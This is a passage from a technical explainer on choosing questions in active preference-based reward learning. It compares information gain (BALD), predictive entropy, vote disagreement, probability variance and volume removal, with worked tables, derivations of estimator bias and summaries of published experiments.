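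For the robot, the predictive entropy is h(0.575), or 0.984 bits. The expected entropy is the average of h(0.88) and h(0.27), which is 0.684 bits. The difference is again 0.300 bits. Mutual information is called mutual because learning the answer reduces uncertainty about the reward function by as much, on average, as learning the reward function would reduce uncertainty about the answer.

In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık and colleagues describe the predictive entropy as the robot's uncertainty about the answer and the expected entropy as the person's own uncertainty when choosing. Their example is a robot learning how fast to reach for a plate, with all speeds from 0 to 10 metres per second equally plausible. Asking the user to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second would halve the range if people never made mistakes. But people can't see the difference, so the expected entropy is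 close to one bit, and subtracting it from the predictive entropy leaves almost no information gain.

### What the rearrangement saves

Computing the entropy of a posterior over 5,377 network weights would require its density in 5,377 dimensions. Houlsby and colleagues point out that entropy estimates from samples are prone to bias, and that the original expression is not well defined for a Gaussian process, which has infinitely many parameters. Earlier methods used the entropy of a Gaussian or low-dimensional approximation to the posterior. The entropy of the answer is easier to compute because it is h of a single probability.

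The rearranged form also avoids refitting the models for each candidate pair. With Zhou and Biyik's pool of 150,000 pairs, the original form would require 1.5 million training runs to choose each question with a five-member ensemble.

Hypothetical refits can also distort the score. The Informative Vector Machine, an earlier method for Gaussian processes, approximates the posterior update for each candidate to compute the fall in parameter entropy. Houlsby and colleagues tested it on artificial data with a cluster of noisy points, where it mostly selected points of one class. Its approximate posterior narrowed quickly, but this was an artefact of the biased selection. BALD uses the current posterior without approximating the next one, although errors in the current posterior still affect its scores.

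### The estimate from M samples

With M posterior samples, an average over the samples replaces the average over the posterior. Shin and colleagues use this estimate with both ensembles and dropout:

```
for each candidate query:
    for i = 1 to M:
        p[i] = logistic(beta * (return_i(first) - return_i(second)))
    predictive = h( (p[1] + ... + p[M]) / M )
    expected   = ( h(p[1]) + ... + h(p[M]) ) / M
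    score      = predictive - expected
ask the query with the highest score
```

The predictive entropy is the entropy of the averaged prediction, while the expected entropy is the average of the individual predictions' entropies. The code has to set h(0) and h(1) to zero because computing 0 times the logarithm of 0 returns an error value. Some programs use natural logarithms, which give the score in nats instead of bits. One nat is about 1.44 bits, so every score changes by the same factor and the ranking stays the same.

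The calculation takes little time even with many samples. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) simulated people who judge how an automated system should choose between recipients of some benefit. In each round, their learner drew 50 random candidate queries and scored each one with 50 posterior samples, so it computed 2,500 sets of answer probabilities per round.

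They also applied the estimate to queries with more than two answers, by letting people report that they were indifferent or torn. Each sample then gives four probabilities instead of one, and the entropy is computed over all four. In one of their settings, 100 such questions reduced the total error in the learned weights to 0.014, compared with 0.16 for 100 forced choices. The people in these tests were simulated and reported their indecision accurately apart from some random noise, but real people might choose "torn" to avoid thinking.

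### Four queries with five samples

In the next table, five ensemble members predict the probability that the person prefers the first option. Entropies are in bits, and the last column is calculated from unrounded values.

| Query | Predictions | Mean | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45, 0.45, 0.55, 0.55, 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.9997 | 0.993 | 0.007 |
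| B | 0.05, 0.05, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.977 | 0.286 | 0.690 |
| C | 0.70, 0.70, 0.70, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.995 | 0.881 | 0.114 |
| D | 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.55 | 0.902 | 0.463 | 0.263 | 0.199 |

Query A is like the two thank-you notes that differ in one comma. It has the highest predictive entropy of the four queries, but almost all of that entropy is noise because every member predicts a probability near 50%. Query B is like the choice between a formal note and a chatty one. Its predictive entropy is slightly lower than A's, but its information gain is about 100 times as large because the members make confident predictions that contradict each other.

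The members also split three to two on query C, but they are much less confident. If one of the three members that favour the first option is right, the person will still pick the second option 30% of the time. A single answer is therefore weak evidence about which members are right, and 0.881 of the 0.995 bits are noise.

For query D, four members are almost certain of the first option, and the fifth is unsure. With probability 0.902 the person picks the first option, and the fifth member's weight falls from 0.20 to 0.12. With probability 0.098 the person picks the second option, and that weight rises from 0.20 to 0.92. The second outcome is informative enough to give D a higher score than C, although D's predictive entropy is less than half of C's. Other ways of scoring disagreement rank these four queries differently.

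### Bounds, and the distance between samples

The score is never negative because h is concave, meaning that a straight line between any two points on its graph lies below the curve. The average of the samples' entropies therefore can't exceed the entropy of their average probability. The two are equal, and the score is zero, only when all the samples give the same probability.

A query that shows the same clip twice should therefore score zero, the lowest possible value, as Bıyık and colleagues note in *Asking Easy Questions*. If the two copies had separate dropout masks, the false disagreement between 0.78 and 0.22 would give the query a score of 0.24 bits, more than query D.

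The predictive entropy is at most one bit and the expected entropy is at least zero, so the score cannot exceed one bit. It reaches one bit only when half the samples are certain of one option and half are certain of the other. Five samples cannot split evenly, so their highest possible score is h(0.4), or 0.971 bits. If people answer at random 10% of the time, the one-bit limit falls to 0.714 bits. Singling out one reward function among a million then takes at least 28 questions, instead of the 20 that could be enough if each gave a full bit.

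The limit is higher with more possible answers. Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026) show in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* that the limit is the logarithm of the number of answers or the number of samples, whichever is smaller. Four possible answers allow up to two bits, but only with at least four samples.

The score is also a measure of distance. Let $\bar{p}$ be the mean of the M predictions. The score equals the average Kullback-Leibler divergence from each sample's prediction to the mean:

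$$\hat{I} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left[p_i \log_2\frac{p_i}{\bar{p}} + (1-p_i)\log_2\frac{1-p_i}{1-\bar{p}}\right]$$

Averaging the terms with $p_i$ in the logarithm gives minus the expected entropy, and averaging the terms with $\bar{p}$ gives the predictive entropy. Their sum is the Jensen-Shannon divergence among the samples. Bıyık and colleagues, and Zhou and Biyik, both implement the score as a single sum of these terms, which gives the same number as the subtraction in the pseudocode.

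If sample *i* is the truth, its divergence is the extra training loss, in bits, that the learner should expect from predicting with the mean instead of with sample *i*. The score is therefore the average extra loss from not knowing which sample is right.

The sum also shows which samples produce the score. In query D, the four confident members have a divergence of 0.100 bits each and the unsure member has 0.597, which is 60% of the total. In query B, the two minority members have 0.974 bits each and the three majority members have 0.501 each. D would score zero without its unsure member, while B would remain a good question if any single member were removed.

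### Why a small ensemble scores too low

Five samples give a lower score on average than the full posterior would, because they underestimate the predictive entropy. The mean of five draws usually differs from the posterior mean, and since h is concave, these errors lower the entropy more than they raise it. The expected entropy is unbiased because it is a plain average over the draws. For independent draws from a fixed distribution, Christensen and colleagues show that the bias is exactly the expected Kullback-Leibler divergence from the mean of the M draws to the mean of the whole posterior.

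Expanding the formulas to second order shows how large this bias is. When the predictions lie close together, h is nearly a parabola over their range, and the score is approximately

$$\hat{I} \approx \frac{1}{2\ln 2}\cdot\frac{\frac{1}{M}\sum_i (p_i - \bar{p})^2}{\bar{p}\,(1-\bar{p})}$$

The numerator is the variance of the predictions. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) proves that, for large datasets, the leading part of the mutual information is likewise a sum of such variances, each divided by the probability of the answer. It also shows that this part shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of data points. The approximation gives 0.007 bits for query A and 0.112 for query C, both close to the exact values. It is too low for B, at 0.580, and too high for D, at 0.253, because the predictions for those two queries lie far apart.

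The variance of M samples around their own mean is on average (1 − 1/M) times the true variance, because that mean shifts towards the sampled values. To second order, the score shrinks by the same factor, so it understates the information by 20% with five samples, 10% with ten and 1% with 100.

To compare this with exact values, suppose that each row of the table describes a whole posterior. For query D, 80% of the posterior weight then predicts 0.99 and 20% predicts 0.55. A learner that draws five independent samples gets these scores on average:

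| Query | True information | Average score from five samples | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0069 | 0.0056 | 20% |
| B | 0.690 | 0.563 | 18% |
| C | 0.114 | 0.092 | 20% |
| D | 0.199 | 0.144 | 28% |

The shortfall is nearly the same for A, B and C, so it has little effect on their ranking. Random scatter affects the ranking more. In 33% of cases, all five samples for query D predict 0.99, and D scores zero. If the disagreements over C and D are unrelated, C scores higher than D about 30% of the time, although D is worth nearly twice as much. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) makes the same criticism in general terms, arguing that ensembles of five to ten members undersample the rarer predictions, which particularly affects the estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

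The size of the score matters when the learner uses it to decide whether to ask another question. Bıyık and colleagues give each question a penalty, such as for the user's time, and prove that the learner should stop when no remaining question's score exceeds its penalty. A learner that follows this rule with a five-member ensemble would tend to stop too early, because its scores are biased downward. The simulations by Bıyık and colleagues used 100 samples, which makes the bias negligible.

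Multiplying every score by M/(M − 1) would correct the second-order error, but Christensen and colleagues warn that no such factor is right for all queries, and D's 28% shortfall bears this out. They use a jackknife correction instead, which recomputes the predictive entropy with each sample left out in turn. If $\bar{p}_{-i}$ is the mean without sample *i*, the corrected predictive entropy is

$$M\,h(\bar{p}) - \frac{M-1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} h(\bar{p}_{-i})$$

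The learner subtracts the usual expected entropy from this estimate. The correction needs no further runs of the models, and it removed most of the dependence on ensemble size in tests on two sets of labelled images. It is less dependable for a single query. For query B, it gives a predictive entropy of 1.12 bits, above the 1-bit maximum for an answer with two possible values.

Another limitation concerns queries that look almost settled. Suppose models with 98% of the posterior weight give the first option a probability of 1, and the rest give it a probability of 0. The answer then contains no noise, and all 0.141 bits of predictive entropy are information. Five samples cannot represent this situation, because each one carries 20% of the weight. With a mean of 0.98, they contain the least noise when four predictions are 1 and one is 0.9, which yields 0.094 bits of noise and 0.048 bits of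 information. Christensen and colleagues prove that no other set of predictions does better when there are two possible answers. As a result, once the mean of five predictions exceeds about 93% for either option, the estimate attributes more than half of the uncertainty to noise, whatever the individual predictions are.

More samples reduce all these errors, but Shin and colleagues found little practical benefit in one test. They learned a reward for a simulated hopping robot and then trained the robot on it. With ensembles of 3, 7 and 14 members, the robot's final returns were 1,089, 1,092 and 1,129. With 15, 30 and 60 dropout passes, they were 1,064, 1,117 and 1,087. Each setting was run with only three random seeds, so differences this small could be due to chance. Extra samples also cannot correct a poor approximation to the posterior. As the number of dropout masks grows, the score converges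 to the information gain under the dropout distribution, which may differ from the information gain under the true posterior.

### Information about the reward or about the noise

The score counts information about everything on which the samples differ, including things that may not be of interest. Suppose all the samples have the same reward function, with a difference of 2 between the options, but β is 0.5 in half the samples and 2 in the rest. The predictions are 0.73 and 0.98, and the score is 0.108 bits, all of which is information about how carefully the person answers.

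Houlsby and colleagues handle this by dividing the parameters into those of interest, $\theta^+$, and nuisance parameters, $\theta^-$. The learner averages over the nuisance parameters before it takes any entropy:

$$I(\theta^+; y) = H\big(\mathbb{E}_{\theta^+,\theta^-}[P(y)]\big) - \mathbb{E}_{\theta^+}\Big[H\big(\mathbb{E}_{\theta^- \mid \theta^+}[P(y)]\big)\Big]$$

In the example, both terms become h(0.857), so the score correctly falls to zero. Computing the score requires a nested average, with several noise settings for each reward function. Bıyık and colleagues face a similar nested average in *Asking Easy Questions*. They offer an alternative that takes less computation, with some loss, by scoring the information about the reward and the noise together.

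Ordinary ensembles can produce the same effect with a fixed β, because scaling the returns is equivalent to scaling β. If one member predicts a return difference of 1 and another predicts 4, both with β = 1, their predicted probabilities are again 0.73 and 0.98. The plain score gives this query 0.108 bits, even though the members agree on which option is better.

### A closed form for Gaussian processes

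A learner that models the reward with a Gaussian process can compute the score without drawing any reward models. Houlsby and colleagues assume that a person prefers the first option with probability $\Phi(g)$. Here $g$ is the difference in reward between the options, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the logistic function. After approximate inference, $g$ has a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The variance is the sum of the variances of the two rewards minus twice their covariance, so whatever the two rewards have in common cancels. The score is then

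$$I \approx h\left(\Phi\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)\right) - \frac{C}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+C^2}}\exp\left(-\frac{\mu^2}{2(\sigma^2+C^2)}\right), \qquad C = \sqrt{\frac{\pi\ln 2}{2}} \approx 1.04$$

The first term, the predictive entropy, is exact when $g$ is Gaussian. The second, the expected entropy, requires a further approximation that replaces the curve $h(\Phi(g))$ with the bell curve $\exp(-g^2/(\pi\ln 2))$. The two curves never differ by more than 0.003 bits.

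Suppose two queries both have μ = 0, so the learner predicts 50/50 and the predictive entropy is one bit for each. If σ = 0.1, the learner puts nearly all its probability on the options being about equally good, and the formula gives 0.005 bits. If σ = 3, it predicts a clear preference but gives both directions equal probability, and the formula gives 0.67 bits. The formula is also smooth for most practical choices of Gaussian process, so a learner can use gradients to adjust the options until the question is as informative as possible, instead of searching a fixed pool.

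Houlsby and colleagues tested the approximations on a cancer classification dataset, which involved no preferences. They found the most informative query by extensive sampling and calculated how much less information the approximate method's choice provided. The bell curve alone lost 0.16%. Replacing the true posterior with a Gaussian had a much larger effect. The loss was 7.5% with expectation propagation, which fits the Gaussian by repeatedly matching means and variances, and about 41% with the Laplace approximation. The preference learner of Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues also uses the Laplace approximation, but a result from one classification dataset is not enough to determine how much information it loses.

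BoTorch, an open-source optimisation library from Meta, combines the two approaches for pairwise queries. It computes the predictive entropy with the closed form and estimates the expected entropy from 1,024 random draws of $g$. Each draw is a single number instead of a whole reward model, so sampling takes almost no time. This also avoids the downward bias of small ensembles, which comes entirely from the predictive entropy. However, the two terms no longer average over the same samples, so scores are no longer guaranteed to be non-negative, and a nearly uninformative query can score slightly below zero.

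## Turning the split into a rule for choosing questions

An acquisition rule turns the samples' predictions for a question into a single score. Information gain subtracts the expected noise from the total uncertainty, but many learners use simpler rules that skip the subtraction or measure the spread of the predictions directly. These rules often pick different questions.

### Four scores for the same predictions

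As before, $p_i$ is the probability that sample *i* gives to the first option, and $\bar{p}$ is the mean over M samples. A sample votes for the first option if $p_i$ is above 0.5, and $v$ is the fraction of samples that vote for it.

| Rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Predictive entropy | $h(\bar{p})$ |
| Vote disagreement | $v(1-v)$ |
| Probability variance | $\frac{1}{M}\sum_i (p_i-\bar{p})^2$ |
| Information gain | $h(\bar{p})-\frac{1}{M}\sum_i h(p_i)$ |

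The four queries from the previous section get these scores, with both entropy columns in bits:

| Query | Predictions | Predictive entropy | Vote disagreement | Probability variance | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45, 0.45, 0.55, 0.55, 0.55 | 0.9997 | 0.24 | 0.0024 | 0.007 |
| B | 0.05, 0.05, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.977 | 0.24 | 0.194 | 0.690 |
| C | 0.70, 0.70, 0.70, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.995 | 0.24 | 0.038 | 0.114 |
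| D | 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.55 | 0.463 | 0 | 0.031 | 0.199 |

No two rules give the same order. Predictive entropy ranks A first, because every member predicts a probability close to one half, and ranks B third. Vote disagreement is equal for A, B and C, because the members split three to two on each. It is zero for D, because all five members favour the first option, though one barely does. Probability variance and information gain both rank B first and A last, but they rank C and D in opposite orders.

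Scoring pairs by votes also produces many tied scores. Five members can split only five to nothing, four to one or three to two, so the only possible scores are 0, 0.16 and 0.24. In a pool of 150,000 pairs, many are likely to share the top score, and the learner has to choose among them some other way, such as by their order in the file.

Vote disagreement is the variance of the predictions after rounding each one to 0 or 1. Rounding turns both 0.55 and 0.95 into 1, so it erases the difference between A and B.

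Probability variance works better on A because it has a split of its own. A two-way answer with probability $p$ has variance $p(1-p)$, and

$$\bar{p}(1-\bar{p}) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_i p_i(1-p_i) + \mathrm{Var}(p)$$

The left side is the total variance of the answer, the sum on the right is the average noise, and $\mathrm{Var}(p)$ is the spread across samples. For A, the total is 0.2499, of which 0.2475 is noise and 0.0024 is spread. For B, the total is 0.242, of which 0.048 is noise and 0.194 is spread. A rule that uses $\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})$ as the variance includes the noise, so it ranks queries exactly as predictive entropy does.

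### Why variance and information gain swap C and D

Information gain has the same structure as this variance split, with $h(p)$ in place of $p(1-p)$. The previous section used an approximation that links the two scores, and a Taylor expansion shows where it comes from. In nats, the second derivative of $h$ is $-1/(p(1-p))$, so for predictions close to their mean

$$h(p_i) \approx h(\bar{p}) + h'(\bar{p})(p_i-\bar{p}) - \frac{(p_i-\bar{p})^2}{2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})}$$

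Averaging over the samples removes the middle term, because deviations from a mean add up to zero. Subtracting the average from $h(\bar{p})$ leaves

$$I \approx \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p)}{2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})}\ \text{nats}$$

Information gain is therefore roughly the probability variance divided by a number that shrinks as the average prediction approaches 0 or 1. C has a mean of 0.54, so its variance of 0.038 is divided by 0.497. D has a slightly smaller variance, 0.031, but its mean is 0.902, so the divisor is only 0.177. The approximation gives 0.077 nats for C and 0.175 for D. The true value for D is 0.138, but the approximation correctly ranks D above C.

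The divisor reflects how much evidence an answer carries. Suppose two equally plausible samples give probabilities of 0.45 and 0.55 that the person will pick the first option. Either answer is only 1.2 times as likely under one sample as under the other, so the learner's beliefs hardly move. Now suppose the probabilities are 0.89 and 0.99. The variance is still 0.0025, but if the person picks the second option, the first sample gave that answer a probability of 11% and the other only 1%, so the answer strongly favors the first sample. The person is expected to pick the second option only 6% of the time, yet the expected information is still about five times as large as for the first pair.

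Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, derived a similar relation for image classifiers to explain why the variance of predicted probabilities, which they call a somewhat ad hoc measure, works fairly well in practice. They replaced $\log p$ with $p-1$, the first term of its expansion around $p = 1$, and found that the leading term of the information gain is proportional to the variance. With two possible answers, that term is $2\,\mathrm{Var}(p)$, without the divisor $2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})$. The two formulas agree at $\bar{p} = 0.5$, where the divisor is one half. For the lopsided query D, the version without the divisor gives 0.062 nats, less than half the true value, so D still ranks below C.

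That version is still useful as a lower bound. The second derivative of $h$ is at most −4, so the information gain of a pairwise query is at least $2\,\mathrm{Var}(p)$ nats. A query with high probability variance is therefore informative under the samples' own predictions. Ranking by variance can miss informative queries with lopsided predictions, but it will not give a high score to a near coin toss like A.

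The spread of the return differences is a less reliable guide. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning with Image Data* (2017), which used BALD with dropout to choose images for labelling, describes images with a high BALD score as equivalent to those with high variance in the logits, the numbers that a classifier converts into probabilities. In the Bradley-Terry model, the logit is β times the difference in returns. A small change in the logit changes the probability by $p(1-p)$ times as much, so the approximation becomes

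$$I \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})\,\mathrm{Var}(\text{logit})\ \text{nats}$$

The factor $\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})$ now multiplies the variance instead of dividing it, so a large spread in the logits can give little information when $\bar{p}$ is near 0 or 1. Suppose β = 1 and two samples predict return differences of 4.6 and 9.2. The variance of the logits is 5.3, compared with 3.1 for query D. But the samples' probabilities are 0.99 and 0.9999, and the expected information gain is 0.005 bits, less than for query A. Both samples predict a much higher return for the first option and differ only in how much higher. The learner should therefore convert return differences into probabilities and measure the spread of those probabilities.

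### When all four rules agree

Suppose every sample is certain, so that each $p_i$ is 0 or 1. Then $h(p_i) = 0$ for every sample and the expected entropy vanishes. The mean prediction $\bar{p}$ is simply the vote share $v$, so information gain and predictive entropy both equal $h(v)$, while vote disagreement and probability variance both equal $v(1-v)$. The two functions have different values, but both peak at an even split and fall off symmetrically on either side:

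| Split among five certain members | $v(1-v)$ | $h(v)$ in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 2 | 0.24 | 0.971 |
| 4 to 1 | 0.16 | 0.722 |
| 5 to 0 | 0 | 0 |

All four rules therefore rank the queries identically, and the learner loses nothing by counting votes. This happens in the high-low game that Seung and colleagues used to introduce query by committee, because the teacher in that game never makes a mistake.

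The rules can rank questions differently only when the amount of noise in the answers varies between questions. If people answered wrongly 5% of the time on every question, each sample would predict 0.05 or 0.95 for every pair. The expected entropy would then always be 0.286 bits, and subtracting it from every score would not change the order. Houlsby and colleagues trace the predictive entropy rule to maximum entropy sampling, which statisticians designed for measurements with equal noise everywhere. Leaving out the expected entropy is safe in that setting, but not with the Bradley-Terry model, where the noise depends on how close the two returns are.

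Queries A and B differ only in this respect. Multiplying β by 14.7 would turn A's predictions of 0.45 and 0.55 into B's predictions of 0.05 and 0.95. The votes would stay the same because β does not affect which option a sample favours.

This insensitivity to β can also be an advantage. Counting votes requires no estimate of how noisy people's answers are, and it ignores the arbitrary scale of each ensemble member's returns. In the earlier example of two members that predict return differences of 1 and 4, information gain is 0.108 bits, while vote disagreement is zero. Votes may therefore pick better questions when members differ mostly in scale. In published comparisons, the results of Shin and colleagues favoured disagreement, while those of Zhou and Biyik favoured information gain.

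### A block of noisy points

Houlsby and colleagues built an artificial dataset to show what happens when noise is concentrated in one place. It has two classes of points, with a block of noisy points on the boundary between them. A good learner should avoid choosing points from the block, because labels there give little information about the rest of the data. The researchers chose which points to label using BALD, predictive entropy, vote counting and several other methods, and measured how quickly the classifier improved on test data.

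Predictive entropy did poorly, as expected. Inside the block, the best possible prediction is close to 50%, so its entropy stays high however many labels the learner collects, and the rule keeps choosing questions from there.

Vote counting also did poorly. When the true probability is near 50%, some posterior samples give a probability just above 50% and others just below, so their votes split evenly, as on query A. Houlsby and colleagues, who tried committees of two and of 100, write that the vote criterion "discards confidence in the predictions". A larger committee does not help, because it only measures the even split more precisely. BALD avoids this problem with the same samples by comparing their probabilities instead of their votes.

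The damage was much smaller on other data. Predictive entropy matched BALD on an artificial checkerboard with no noise, as the noiseless limit implies. It also kept up on many of the real classification datasets, which Houlsby and colleagues take as a sign that these datasets contain little noise. They also counted how many more labels than BALD each method needed to reach 97.5% of the performance of a classifier trained on the whole pool. Entropy and vote counting came close to BALD but usually needed more. BALD sometimes did badly on the first few labels, possibly because the model's fixed settings let it overfit, so the researchers suggest choosing these points at random.

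How much worse a preference learner does with the simpler rules therefore depends on how many near ties its pool contains. There may be many, because an agent that has settled into one way of walking produces clips that look much alike. Given two such clips, the person is about equally likely to prefer either one, and the reward models also predict close to 50/50.

### Two practices called disagreement

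Whether the noisy block is a warning about a published method depends on how that method defines "disagreement". Papers use the word for both vote disagreement and probability variance, and many trace it to the same passage. In that passage, Christiano and colleagues had each ensemble member "predict which segment will be preferred" and selected the pairs whose predictions had the highest variance across members. The prediction could be a choice of segment, which makes the rule a vote count, or the probability that the person prefers a given segment.

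Later researchers read the passage in both ways. Shin and colleagues cite it and compute the variance of the predicted label as $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the fraction of samples that favour one trajectory. Zhou and Biyik also use the variance of the predicted label. *SURF* (2022), a method that adds unlabelled and altered clips to the training data, cites the passage but takes the variance of the predicted probabilities. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a set of test tasks for preference learning, also describes the score as a variance across preference predictors that each output a probability.

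On the four example queries, A, B and C tie under the first reading, while B and A differ by a factor of 81 under the second. Two studies that report whether "disagreement" beat random questions may therefore have tested different rules. It is unclear which version Christiano and colleagues used, but they call it a crude approximation, report that it made results worse on some tasks, and say that a learner should ideally use the expected value of the information in a query.

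"Entropy" has a similar ambiguity. *PEBBLE* (2021), an algorithm that trains an agent and its reward model together, offers ensemble disagreement and entropy as separate ways to choose queries. Lee and colleagues describe its entropy as that of a single preference predictor, with no averaging over samples. For query B, the average prediction has an entropy of 0.977 bits, but each member is 95% confident and has an entropy of only 0.286 bits. A learner with one network would therefore give B a low score and pass over the best question of the four. The entropy of the average prediction does reflect disagreement between members, but it cannot separate that disagreement from noise.

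### Volume removal

Robotics researchers derived a selection rule, called volume removal, in a different way. *APReL* (2021), which presents a software library for active reward learning, traces the rule to a 2017 paper by Sadigh and colleagues. They modelled the reward as a weighted sum of trajectory features, such as speed or distance from the road's edge. Each possible set of weights is a point in a space, and each answer makes some region of that space less plausible. The robot asks the question expected to remove the most volume from the space.

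Noisy answers never rule out a hypothesis completely. Instead, the learner multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability it gave to the person's answer, and the removed volume is the total weight that disappears. An answer $y$ with average probability $\bar{p}(y)$ leaves $\bar{p}(y)$ of the total and removes the rest. Averaged over the two answers to a pairwise query, the removed volume is

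$$\sum_y \bar{p}(y)\,(1-\bar{p}(y)) = 2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})$$

Averaged over the delivery robot's speed and coffee hypotheses, the probability that the owner picks the fast run is 0.575. Picking the fast run removes 0.425 of the weight and picking the other run removes 0.575, so the expected removal is 0.489.

Now suppose the robot shows the owner the same run twice. Both hypotheses predict 0.5, so either answer cuts each one's weight from 0.5 to 0.25. This removes half the total weight, or volume, which is more than the 0.489 removed by the sensible question. But Bayes' rule then rescales the weights to add up to one, which returns both hypotheses to 0.5, so the robot has learned nothing from the answer.

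*Asking Easy Questions*, by Bıyık and colleagues, proves that this problem is general. With K options, the expected removal can never exceed $1 - 1/K$, and a query made of K identical trajectories always reaches that limit. With two options, a question on which confident hypotheses split evenly reaches it too, so the rule gives the same score to an excellent question and a useless one. For pairs, the expected removal is $2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})$, which depends only on the average prediction. It ranks pairwise queries exactly as predictive entropy does, so volume removal makes the same mistake as the entropy rule. It gives A 0.4998, C 0.497, B 0.484 and D 0.177.

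Roboticists had good reason to like volume removal. As *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) explains, it is submodular, meaning that a question removes no more volume after other questions than it would have removed before them. This guarantees that a greedy learner, which picks one question at a time, is not far behind the best possible sequence. But the guarantee covers only the volume removed, and even a question with identical options removes a lot of volume. Bıyık and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for information gain, assuming a finite set of queries and no sampling error. The greedy learner needs at most about three times as many questions as the best sequence to be sure of getting 95% of its information.

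Volume removal had also worked well in earlier experiments, even though it gives its highest score to useless questions. Bıyık and colleagues attribute this success to imperfect optimisation. The robots in those experiments searched a continuous space of trajectories, and the search often got stuck at a local optimum, a question that scored higher than its neighbours but not highest overall. Such questions can be informative, unlike a pair of identical trajectories, which gets the highest score. A learner that scores every pair in a fixed pool always finds the highest-scoring one, so it lacks this protection. Even if the pool contains no exact duplicates, pairs of nearly identical trajectories will score close to the maximum.

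Letting people answer "about equal" partly fixes this. Bıyık and colleagues add this third answer to the choice model with a parameter δ, the smallest difference in reward that a person can perceive. With their setting of δ = 1, the model predicts that someone who sees identical clips will say "about equal" 46% of the time and pick each clip 27% of the time. The expected removal is then 0.642, against a maximum of 0.667 for three possible answers, so identical clips no longer score highest but still come close. The information gain from identical clips is still exactly zero. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) compared the two methods again and found that the extra answer greatly improved volume removal, but learning was still faster with information gain.

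### Questions that people can answer

Questions that give the learner little information also tend to frustrate the person answering them. Information gain subtracts the person's uncertainty about their answer, so it favours questions that would be easy to answer under any of the plausible reward functions. Bıyık and colleagues make this their main argument for the rule, which they tested with simulated and real users.

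The simulations covered an abstract linear system, a car in traffic, a robot that tosses objects into baskets and an arm that reaches around obstacles. For each task, the researchers simulated 100 users, each with a random set of reward weights, and prepared 500,000 candidate queries. They measured progress by the cosine of the angle between the true and learned weights, which is 1 when the two point in the same direction. The learner improved faster with information gain than with volume removal on all four tasks, with and without the "about equal" answer. The simulated users also gave fewer wrong answers than with volume removal, especially to the early questions, where a mistake can mislead the learner for longest. They gave only slightly fewer wrong answers than with randomly chosen questions.

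In the study with real people, 15 participants used the driving and tossing simulations and 12 worked with a physical Fetch robot, a mobile base with an arm. Each participant first ranked the task's features by importance, to encourage consistent answers. They then answered 30 questions, 15 from each method, in random order and without knowing which method had produced each one. After every question, they rated how easy the choice had been on a seven-point scale and said whether they could tell the two options apart.

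Participants rated the information gain questions as easier in all three settings (p < 0.005). Volume removal also produced several pairs that participants could not tell apart, and information gain avoided this problem. The difference was significant for driving (p < 0.05) and tossing (p < 0.005). After those two tasks, participants watched one trajectory optimised for each learned reward function and significantly preferred the one from information gain (p < 0.05). The researchers left the Fetch robot out of this last test because computing its optimal trajectories would have taken too long.

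This is good evidence against volume removal, even with so few participants, because the ratings, the indistinguishable pairs and the final preferences all agree with the theory. Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, replaced volume removal with information gain because of these failures. But the study did not test vote disagreement or probability variance. Since volume removal ranks pairs as predictive entropy does, the study in effect compared information gain with the entropy rule. Probability variance, like information gain, would have avoided identical pairs, so it might have produced questions that were just as easy.

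The rule also counts a question as hard only when the options have similar rewards. Two trajectories can differ greatly in reward and still be hard to compare, for example if one is faster, the other is safer and they change lanes at different times. Bıyık and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty from the score that is small when the options differ mainly in one feature, so that the person has only one thing to judge. They also suggest giving the expected entropy more weight, which would make questions easier but less informative. They point out that all of this depends on the choice model. If that model is wrong about how people choose, the score will favour questions that people don't actually find easy.

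Near ties are less wasteful when people can report them. In one test by Lee and colleagues, a simulated teacher marked two clips of a four-legged robot as equally good whenever their returns were close. Probability variance and single-network entropy produced more of these ties than random selection did, yet the robot ended up walking better. A reported tie shows that the two returns are close, which rules out every reward model that predicted a large difference. If the person has to pick one of the two clips, the choice is nearly random and provides little information.

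## When the information score misleads

Information gain handles near ties better than vote counting does because it uses the samples' probabilities. Those probabilities come from an assumed model of how people answer, and if that model is wrong, the learner can mistake noise for information or the reverse. The score can also mislead when the model is right, because it gives equal weight to every bit of information about the reward parameters, including information that will never affect what the agent does.

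### The scale of the rewards

With β = 1, two samples that predict return differences of +0.5 and −0.5 give the first option probabilities of 0.62 and 0.38, and the question scores 0.044 bits. If both differences are ten times as large, the probabilities become 0.993 and 0.007 and the score rises to 0.94 bits. The samples still disagree about which option is better, but each now predicts that the person will answer almost without error.

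Rescaling can also change which question comes first:

| Return differences | Score in bits | Score after multiplying by ten |
|---|---|---|
| +0.5 and −0.5 | 0.044 | 0.94 |
| +4 and 0 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

In the first row, the samples differ on which option is better. In the second row, they differ on whether the first option is much better or the two are equal. The learner selects the second question at the original scale and the first question at the larger scale.

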